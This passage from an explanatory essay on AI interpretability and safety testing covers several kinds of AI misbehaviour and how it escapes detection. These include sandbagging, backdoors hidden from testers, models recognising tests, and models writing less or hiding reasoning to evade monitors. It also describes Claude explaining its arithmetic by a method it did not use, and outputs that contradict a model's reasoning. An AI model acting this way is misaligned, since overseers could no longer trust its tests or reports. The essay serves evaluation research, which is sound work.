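Another medical case was less clear. The model suggested asking a breathless man with swollen ankles about chest pain. This was a good question, but Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell from the graph whether the model was comparing the likely diagnoses or responding to something simpler.

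### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Most people learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down 5, carrying 1 and then adding the tens. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a different method when it has to answer immediately. To identify that method, Ameisen and colleagues gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature.

Some features responded to a number's rough size and others to its last digit. On one path through the network, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to "the sum is near 92". On another, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 led to "the sum ends in 5". The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer.

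The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised table, and Ameisen and colleagues give a mathematical reason for expecting such entries. A feature's input is the sum of a contribution from each number. Suppose a feature was active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3 because both make 5. Its inputs for those two sums add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs use the same four contributions. If the first two inputs are positive, at least one of the others must be too, so the feature would also respond to a sum that makes 4 or 6. A network therefore can't get from the separate numbers to a general "makes 5" feature in a single step, and needs something like a table in between.

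The researchers tested the two paths by suppressing parts of them. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 while keeping the rough size of the original sum. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, although the same logic would give 92. The experiments support the view that the two paths are separate, but the graph doesn't predict every digit.

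Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it got 95. It described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. They traced that conversation too and found the same features as before, but no sign of the method the model had described. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them through a separate process that gave it no insight into its own workings.

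A tester who accepted the model's explanation would still expect the right answer here, but the two methods would lead to different errors. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85. A model that combines a reliable last digit with an estimate gets the sum wrong by ten or more if the estimate is too far off.

Tracing also showed that the model uses the feature for 6 and 9 in contexts as varied as tables of astronomical measurements, a column of business costs and academic references. One reference was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960, so a volume's year is its number plus 1959. The model has to add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 to get 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

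This is relevant to the generality problem, the question of which tasks a tester should treat as alike. Completing a reference and adding two numbers look like different skills, and a person could easily have one without the other. If both depend on the same feature in a model, success at one is some evidence about the other, and damage to that feature should affect both. To complete a reference, the model must also recognise that the task requires addition, and Lindsey and colleagues had not worked out how it does so.

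### From one prompt to all prompts

An attribution graph explains one output for one prompt. To predict what a network would do with other prompts, researchers would like to read the weights between features without running any text through the network. For two features in the same token's stream, the connecting weight is a fixed number, as it is for two neurons.

Ameisen and colleagues found that a plain list of these weights is often misleading. Millions of features share the stream, so almost all of them are connected, including pairs that are never active together. A large weight between such a pair has no effect on what the model does. In the test model, many of the strongest connections to a feature for naming a game came from features with no clear link to games.

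The connections made more sense when the researchers considered only the features active on addition problems, or when they weighted each connection by how often its two features were active together. Both methods depend on a collection of texts. If the collection contains no example of some unusual behaviour, the connections responsible for that behaviour may look meaningless.

Even two-digit addition appeared to rely on many rough rules that support one another. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, working at the same time, found that language models represent numbers partly as positions on circles, with the positions repeating every 2, 5, 10 or 100, much as in Nanda's network. Ameisen and colleagues think the features they found are versions of the same method at different levels of precision, though some, such as one for sums that begin with 9, don't fit.

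### Training a network to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid the tangle by training small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few places.

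They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do it with every other part fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. One neuron in the first layer activates at any quotation mark. A second activates positively for a double mark and negatively for a single mark. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes.

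Gao and colleagues studied the circuit a model uses to close nested lists and predicted a failure they had not yet seen in a test. The model estimates how deeply nested it is in a list by averaging a signal over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. When they tried long lists, the model did close them wrongly.

The drawback is that models with so few connections need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models with the same ability. The researchers also had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They made a first attempt at linking a sparse model to an ordinary one, so that the sparse model could help explain the ordinary one. Unless that works at scale, the method can't be used to assess existing models.

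### Are ordinary neurons already readable?

Researchers use transcoders and sparse training because they believe ordinary neurons are too tangled to study. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers, including himself, had misread the evidence for this belief. If he is right, investigators can trace circuits in the original network without worrying about what a transcoder missed or rearranged.

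Much of Cammarata's case concerns InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network in which researchers had found neurons that seemed to mix unrelated things. Almost no neuron in its last layer was easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements, without making it larger or changing the training data, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories. One neuron might respond to all cars, for example, where a larger network had several for different kinds. Under the superposition hypothesis, smaller networks should instead pack more unrelated concepts into each neuron.

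He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron first detects one thing and comes to detect related things during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think that the things it detects are unrelated.

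For language models, Cammarata's evidence was more preliminary. He counted a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling each a pole. In Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, he estimated that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata credits better tools and newer models for the difference, but says the figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as a single job.

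In November, his colleagues published more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For each token, they removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations in the chosen experts. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9 per cent. If the loss had started at 2, for example, this rise would have lowered the probability that the model typically gives the correct token from about 13.5 to 12.8 per cent.

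Next they had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each one. Another model used the description to predict whether a neuron would become strongly active in a given passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. This is an easy test, because even a rough description of a neuron for Colorado is enough to distinguish a passage about Denver from a recipe. A passage about Utah would be a harder test. The 95 per cent figure is also less impressive than it sounds because strong activation is rare. If a neuron is strongly active in one passage in a thousand, and the prediction is wrong 5 per cent of the time in either direction, only about one in fifty of the passages the model picks out will strongly activate the neuron.

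In a stricter test, the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its activations with those a model predicted, token by token, from the description. For strong activations, this undid 73 per cent of the damage they considered repairable. They could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results are better evidence than the 95 per cent figure, because a vague description would be unlikely to produce them.

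The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it. That commercial interest in the claim makes checks from outside the company especially useful. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) provided one by testing what share of its neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

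The group also pointed out that Tigges and colleagues had left the model's shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. Once inneratom-ai counted its neurons, the share that Goodfire had kept rose from 7.8 to about 18 per cent. The group reduced this to 12 per cent by ranking all the neurons together. Most neuron activations therefore seem dispensable on ordinary text, but fewer than the original figure suggests, and the number that matter increases as models grow. A particular behaviour may need far fewer neurons. Transluce found in 2025 that about a hundred were enough to control whether a model matched its verbs to their subjects.

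Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, gave Cammarata more support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They judged neurons by what they write to the residual stream as well as by what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the Bible. It added "John" in both cases, for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so it looks polysemantic only if one considers just what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

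In a second article, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using directions found by training.

These findings conflict with an earlier comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, in which transcoder features scored substantially better than neurons for interpretability, even after the researchers discarded weak neuron activations. But its automated scores were based mainly on which texts activated a neuron, and the "John" example shows how this method can miss what the neuron does.

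Even if individual neurons are readable, concepts may be in superposition elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects concepts to overlap in the residual stream, which has much more to store in a limited space. She doubts that they also overlap in the MLP neurons, because overlap everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, an investigator could study the neurons directly and still need probes, lenses or autoencoders to read the residual stream that connects them.

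Other researchers objected that Cammarata's essay promised too much. *Media Monitor (2026)*, Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall outlook much. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

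Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Labelling all of GPT-2's 36,864 neurons would still leave 620 million possible connections between them to explain, plus everything that attention does. Potts's description seems fair for parts of the essay, but less so for the later experiments, in which researchers used descriptions of neurons to predict and control what those neurons did. Researchers have not yet shown that they can combine many such descriptions to predict what a whole model will do.

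The predictions may also depend on the choice of text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asked which documents Goodfire had used and proposed trying the methods on gibberish, on patterns a model has to learn from the prompt itself, and on prompts designed to defeat its safety training. A neuron's description might be accurate for encyclopedias and news stories but wrong for an attacker's prompt, where a safety tester needs it most.

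## Whether testing can show what a model cannot do

If a model fails every time testers ask it to do something dangerous, it may lack the capability, or the testers may have missed an unusual prompt that an attacker could find. In the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, q was the probability that a capable model would fail every test. The smaller q is, the more strongly a run of failures suggests that the model lacks the capability. So testing can support the claim that a model can't do something only if testers can make q small and have good reason to believe it is small.

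### What a clean record proves

The simplest way to look for rare behaviour is to try many inputs. The rule that n clean tests put the failure rate below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence, comes from a short calculation. Suppose a model produces a harmful output in a proportion p of its uses, and testers draw n inputs at random from those uses. The probability that they see no harmful output is

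(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np),

which falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3. If p were above 3/n, the testers would have had a better than 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one harmful output. For 10,000 clean tests the limit is 3 in 10,000, which still allows up to 300,000 harmful outputs in a billion uses.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this rule to public safety tests. A model that gives no harmful responses to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, could still have a failure rate of up to 0.57 per cent, or about one in 174. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 takes almost 3,000 prompts without a failure, more than any of the eight test sets Kaur examined contains. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, still defends such tests for common harms. When comparing failure rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent, 520 prompts without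 a failure multiply the odds of the lower rate by almost 14. For rates of 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, they multiply the odds by only 1.3.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. But people often write test prompts by filling in templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With 25 prompts to a group and a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 prompts are equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones.

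A more serious problem arises when people's inputs differ from the tests. If a model gave harmful answers only in Welsh, a million English tests without a harmful answer would put no limit on how often it harmed Welsh speakers. Kaur compared two public test sets with about 9,000 real messages to chatbots and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. Attackers' messages might look more like the tests, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would allow a comparison.

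To learn what a determined attacker could achieve, testers have to search for the conditions under which the model performs best, and the 3/n rule is of little use for judging how good their search was.

### How testers have missed capabilities

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) reports that adding "Let's think step by step" before each answer raised a language model's accuracy on one set of arithmetic word problems from 18 to 79 per cent. The model's weights did not change, so anyone who had tested it without that sentence would have badly underestimated what it could do.

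A prompt could make a model look capable by supplying the very capability being tested. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts only reasonable prompts, meaning ones that don't do this. Telling a model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary isn't if the question is whether it can translate French words. Kojima's sentence is clearly reasonable by this standard, because it contains no arithmetic.

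Small changes in wording can also affect whether a model answers correctly. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, measured this effect by rewriting each benchmark question in several equivalent ways, such as "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?". They define a question's accessibility as the share of its wordings that a model answers correctly. A model's accessibility profile is the distribution of these shares across the benchmark. It distinguishes between questions the model gets right in every wording, in only some, and in none.

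The researchers tested more than twenty models on six benchmarks. For the typical model, success depended on the wording for 55 per cent of questions in a test of common misconceptions, 37 per cent in a test of general knowledge, and 20 to 24 per cent in two mathematics tests and a test of using software tools. The figure was only 6 per cent for a set of obscure factual questions, because most models could not answer most of them however they were worded.

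Some of this variation could have been chance, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Faghih and colleagues therefore compared five attempts at one wording with one attempt at each of five wordings. In 11 of 12 comparisons, varying the wording significantly raised the chance of at least one success, by up to 9.7 percentage points. So testers who just repeat a prompt will tend to underestimate what a model can do.

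Faghih and colleagues call a question "absent" from a model's abilities if the model failed on every wording they tried, but they warn that it might succeed on others. They typically used seven to ten wordings per question. If a model can answer a tenth of all possible wordings of a question, it will fail on eight randomly chosen ones 43 per cent of the time. They also kept the instructions and tools fixed, so the model might have answered a seemingly absent question with a better set-up.

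The set-up matters even more for agents. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found that on certain agent tasks, differences in elicitation changed the results much more than differences between model versions. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) concludes that testers need hundreds of tasks to measure average performance, but may do better with a few tasks and a lot of effort on each when looking for the upper limit. An agent may fail a long task because of an incidental obstacle, such as a web page that won't load, and people can clear such obstacles by hand only in a small study.

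These examples show that simple tests can have a high q. But testers found the missed abilities by trying harder, so the examples don't show that q stays high when testers make a serious effort.

### What deeper access adds

Testers can do much more if a developer gives them deeper access, and most of it requires no understanding of the network. An advantage of black-box testing is that it shows how a finished product behaves in practice, which is one reason *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit. But Casper and colleagues point out that a black-box tester can't study a model separately from the filters around it. If a request fails, the filter may have blocked an answer that the model could give.

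Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list the forms of access that a company could offer. Each helps to rule out a different innocent-looking reason for a failed test:

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What might otherwise explain a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Query a version without refusals or filters | The model could do the task but refused, or a filter stopped it |
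| Black-box | Read the model's full written reasoning | The model misread the task or decided not to attempt it |
| Grey-box | See the probability of each token | The right answer was possible but too rare to appear in the sample |
| Grey-box | Fine-tune the model on the task | None of the evaluator's prompts brought the ability out |
| White-box | Use the weights to calculate which inputs to try | An effective input exists, but people didn't think of it |

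Token probabilities, for example, make it easier to find rare answers. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 100,000 tries, testers need about 300,000 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. With access to the probabilities, they can feed in that answer and multiply the probabilities of its tokens, which takes one run. This works only for a text they already have, and there may be countless other ways to write an equally dangerous answer. (Some researchers estimate the total probability of a rare kind of output from a model's internals.)

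Access to a model is of little use to evaluators without enough time. Charnock and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Yet two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they can seldom build new tools for the model or repeat a test that went wrong. If evaluators find nothing, they therefore need to report how long they looked and what access they had.

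### Fine-tuning as an upper estimate

Of these methods, fine-tuning comes closest to putting an upper limit on what prompts can achieve. Evaluators can change a model's weights, which most users can't do, and see whether the ability appears. If it doesn't, an ordinary prompt is less likely to bring it out.

To check whether this works, researchers need models that they know have hidden abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues made some by training models to do a task well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The tasks included writing code, solving mathematics problems and answering multiple-choice questions. The researchers then tried to recover the full ability without the password.

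A little training on good examples was usually enough to recover most of the hidden performance. A single example often sufficed on tasks with long answers, while the multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password. The method worked less well on explaining mistakes in code, where performance stayed clearly below what the password unlocked.

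The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that weaker model but often remained far below its own full ability, no matter how many examples they added. They point out that Anthropic had used examples from an earlier Claude model to test Claude 3 for dangerous abilities. This problem gets worse as models become more capable than the people and models that could write examples for them.

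Evaluators who can recognise good answers but can't write them can instead reward the model for its successes. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding. It worked poorly for mathematics because the locked model had learned to imitate one that almost never got the answer right, so there were few successes to reward. A model that recognised the test and held back could cause the same difficulty.

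In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues used a stronger form of locking to hide models' abilities, and found prompts less dependable than fine-tuning for recovering them. Prompts still recovered the ability to answer multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered the ability to write code.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, studied abilities that developers had tried to remove. They applied eight removal methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to make it forget biology that could help someone cause harm. They saved versions at several stages, which gave them 65 models in all, and then tried to bring the knowledge back with five kinds of prompt-based attack and six that altered the model's weights or activations. The most successful removal method, judged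 by how much it removed and how little else it damaged, gave these scores on a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score 25 per cent:

| Model and test | Score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 70% |
| After removal, ordinary questions | 26% |
| After removal, best prompt-based attack | 28% |
| After removal, best attack on weights or activations | 66% |

A tester with only black-box access would have had good reason to think the knowledge was gone. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt-based attack. Some of the researchers also had access to a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models.

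Fine-tuning usually gave a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve, but not a true upper limit. On the model before any removal, the best prompt reached 75 per cent, while the best attack on weights or activations reached only 71. The 65 models also provide less evidence than 65 independent models would, because they all derive from one small model, and others may behave differently.

Fine-tuning can also make a model look more capable than it was, because enough training may teach it an ability that no prompt would have brought out. Evaluators who test an ordinary model usually can't tell whether fine-tuning taught an ability or uncovered it. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided most of this ambiguity by hiding abilities the models already had. The higher estimate is the relevant one if a company publishes the model's weights, since attackers can then train it too, but it may be too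 high for a model that people can only query.

The estimate can also be too low, because fine-tuning a model on a task doesn't show what it could do with better tools or as part of a larger system of agents. Evaluators have to try those separately and in combination.

### Behaviour that no tester can find

Better methods can keep lowering q for many capabilities, but cryptographers have proved that no practical amount of querying can reveal some behaviours. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans (*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, 2022). The company wants a backdoor, a hidden way to make the model approve anyone the company chooses.

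The company can build a backdoor from a digital signature, a string of data that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. It adds a component that checks for a valid signature in small details of the application, such as the last digits of the amount requested. If the signature is there, the model gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise the model works exactly as it did before.

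A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. If that takes 2¹²⁸ guesses, a tester who makes a billion a second will need about 10²² years. For this behaviour, q is practically 1, however long the testing goes on. The proof relies on the standard assumption that nobody can forge signatures quickly. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to make such a backdoor survive further training of the kind used in fine-tuning, so a bank can't rely on such training to remove it.

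A tester with the weights might notice the component that checks signatures. But Goldwasser and colleagues also described backdoors, for two simple kinds of network that start from random numbers, that stay hidden even from someone with all the weights and training data. The dishonest trainer follows the normal procedure but chooses numbers that only look random. Telling these numbers from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no feasible computation can solve.

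Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended this result to some networks with many layers. Their backdoor lets its owner make a large change to an input that hardly affects the output. The altered and honest networks are so alike statistically that even a tester with unlimited computing power would have only a small chance of telling them apart. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa also point out that one of the 2022 backdoors gives its owner no real advantage, since someone without the key can manipulate the network at least as effectively.

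These proofs don't cover an ordinary language model whose weights a tester can read. Bogdanov and colleagues require a network whose first layer compresses the input using fixed random numbers and whose later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. They mention an extension of the earlier work to language models, but it depends on cryptographic methods that are far from practical. The result about querying is much more general and rules out any black-box test that would guarantee the absence of hidden behaviour in every model.

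Some backdoors are easier to uncover. An attacker who can't alter the weights directly may slip misleading examples into the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if the secret rule for triggering a backdoor enters training only through the labels on such examples, a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can recover it. The model had to learn the rule from the examples, so the defender can learn it by repeating the training. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor of this kind that worked for the attacker but that the defender could not recover. However, the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and a tester who doesn't suspect a backdoor won't have any.

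*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) shows more generally that, when computing power is limited, defence against backdoors is impossible for families of functions rich enough that their workings can be hidden.

All these results concern behaviour that someone planted. They don't show that ordinary training produces anything similar. A developer who controlled the whole process has some reason to think nobody added a signature checker, but an outside tester lacks that reason unless the developer can provide evidence of how it trained the model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest ways to get such evidence, including cryptographic proof that the trainer followed an agreed procedure and random numbers supplied by someone other than the trainer. These methods add a lot of computation, and they help much less when the trainer also designs the procedure.

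### What would settle the question

Researchers could settle much of the dispute by measuring q, except for capabilities that someone has locked away with cryptography. Kaur recommends using a positive control, a model known to have the capability, to find out how often a test detects it. One team could hide a capability in some copies of a model but not others. Evaluators could then examine all the copies without knowing which ones had it. The copies without the capability would show how often evaluators accidentally teach it to a model while testing.

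By the 3/n rule, evaluators who found the capability in all of 30 copies that had it could be 95 per cent confident that they would miss it in fewer than about one in ten similar copies. With q below 0.1, a tester who started at even odds that a model had the capability would put the chance at less than 9 per cent after failing to find it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate.

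A capability that researchers hide on purpose may be easier to find than one that training happened to leave hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues found some support for this in a small experiment. Models made to hide a capability from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to reveal it as models made to hide it afterwards, though the number was still small.

A record of how past verdicts held up would answer the objection more directly. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to older models so that others can repeat their tests. Evaluators could also use that access to try new methods on models they had judged incapable of a task, and publish how often they had been wrong. If better methods regularly overturned those verdicts without changing the weights, that would be strong evidence for distrusting claims about what a model cannot do. Testers could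 justifiably make such claims, with a stated chance of error, if the verdicts held up for years of serious attempts to overturn them.

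## Whether models behave the same in tests as in use

Even if testers bring out everything a model can do, they have seen it only in a test. To predict what it will do afterwards, they must assume it behaves the same way when helping a customer or running a company's software. That assumption fails if the model can tell a test from ordinary use and acts on the difference. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether the model mentions it in writing or only its activations show it. A model that recognises a test might refuse a harmful request because it expects someone to grade the answer. It might also score below its ability, either on purpose or because someone trained it to, which researchers call "sandbagging".

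Recognition alone doesn't spoil a test. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate a when it takes the situation for a test and at rate b when it doesn't. It recognises a proportion r of tests, and it mistakes a proportion f of ordinary uses for tests. Then

rate in tests = ra + (1 − r)b

rate in use = fa + (1 − f)b

and the rate in use exceeds the rate in tests by (r − f)(b − a). If r is 0.9, f is 0.1, a is zero and b is 1 per cent, the model misbehaves in 0.1 per cent of tests but 0.9 per cent of uses. The gap disappears if the model can't tell tests from use (r = f), or if it can but behaves the same way in both (a = b). So anyone who distrusts test results on these grounds needs evidence about behaviour as well as recognition.

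### Asking models to spot a test

Researchers usually measure how well a model recognizes tests by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). They score each transcript by how much it looks like a test to the model. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen piece of ordinary use. If three tests score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two real conversations score 0.5 and 0.2, the test scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

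In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked nine leading models to sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. The best model scored 0.83, and the best score on transcripts of agents at work was 0.95. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) puts the upper limit for people at about 0.92.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 746 transcripts and 12 models, many of them newer. The researchers asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether someone wanted a practical task done or wanted to measure the model, and used the share of "test" answers as the score. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. The transcripts and questions differed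 from Needham's, so the two studies' results are only roughly comparable.

The models' scores partly reflected the style of the replies. The identity of the model that wrote the replies accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in scores for real conversations, although it should have made no difference. Every model rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the least like a test.

More realistic tests should be harder to recognise, but sometimes the task itself suggests a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the risks testers care about arise only in high-stakes work that people probably don't yet give to models. A well-informed model given such work therefore has good reason to suspect a test.

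### What models write about tests

Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise that they are being tested when asked. Researchers look for how often models bring this up unprompted by searching the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer.

The rate depends heavily on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks that the company's staff had given to earlier models. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the last turn and had the new model continue it, while another model imitated the tools' responses. A judge asked to pick the real continuation from a pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time, not far below the 50 per cent expected if it couldn't tell them apart. Apollo Research used invented scenarios designed to provoke deception and sabotage.

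| Model | Setting | Share with reasoning about a test |
|---|---|---|
| Several earlier models | Original coding sessions | 0.76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated sessions | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated sessions | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's scenarios | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's scenarios, same reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's scenarios, maximum effort | 50.6% |

In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17 per cent) and Sol in 36 of 100. Apollo said that such low rates weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model so often recognised the tests and the evaluators had only three days. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions that another outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a leading model because it so often voiced awareness of being tested.

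How much to allow for this depends on how often models recognise a test without saying so. Suppose Astra never falsified data when it recognised a test. If it recognised a share r of the tests, its falsification rate in the rest would be 0.17/(1 − r) per cent. The highest share in which it voiced awareness was about 0.5, so if its written reasoning revealed every test it recognised, the rate would be at most about 0.34 per cent, which is still very low. If it recognised 99 per cent of the tests, the rate would be 17 per cent.

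That trust is getting harder to justify. OpenAI reports that Astra is substantially less monitorable than earlier models, meaning that a monitor can less reliably detect misbehaviour from what the model writes and does. Astra's reasoning contained incriminating information less often. Telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning could make it write much less, which sometimes let it escape a monitor that saw only the reasoning. It could also do far more without any written reasoning. According to the news site Forkast, Astra scored 60.9 per cent for controlling its own chain of thought, up from 16.1 per cent for Sol.

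Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, so it shows what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It also expects monitors to catch highly destructive actions even if they see only the actions. Sandbagging, or failing on purpose, is harder to detect because it can look exactly like an honest failure. Astra evaded monitors built to detect sandbagging when OpenAI told it to sandbag.

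*Excerpts and Notes on Mythos Model Card* reports Anthropic's results from tests in which a model carried on compromising a piece of research. In such cases, the output of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, didn't match its reasoning 65 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A monitor that read both the output and the reasoning could notice the mismatch, so the figure is a reason to distrust the output and to keep reading the reasoning while it stays informative, which may not be long. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* gives a very high chance that within a year the reasoning will no longer serve its present purpose. OpenAI is less definite, but says that similar declines in future models would soon leave it much less confident in its monitoring.

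### What probes detect

A model's activations might reveal that it recognises a test even when its output doesn't mention this. Heidari and colleagues found a direction in the activations of each of six open-weight models that separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet when the models answered questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9 per cent of their outputs contained no sign of awareness of being tested.

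Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, compared activations with answers in 11 models. Manek used 203 pairs of examples to find a direction at each layer, by subtracting the average activation for real use from the average for tests. Manek then used the directions to rank 400 other prompts, half tests and half real requests. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had the highest AUROC, 0.873 at its best layer. But when Manek asked it to label the same prompts, only 50.8 per cent of its usable answers were right, about what guessing would give.

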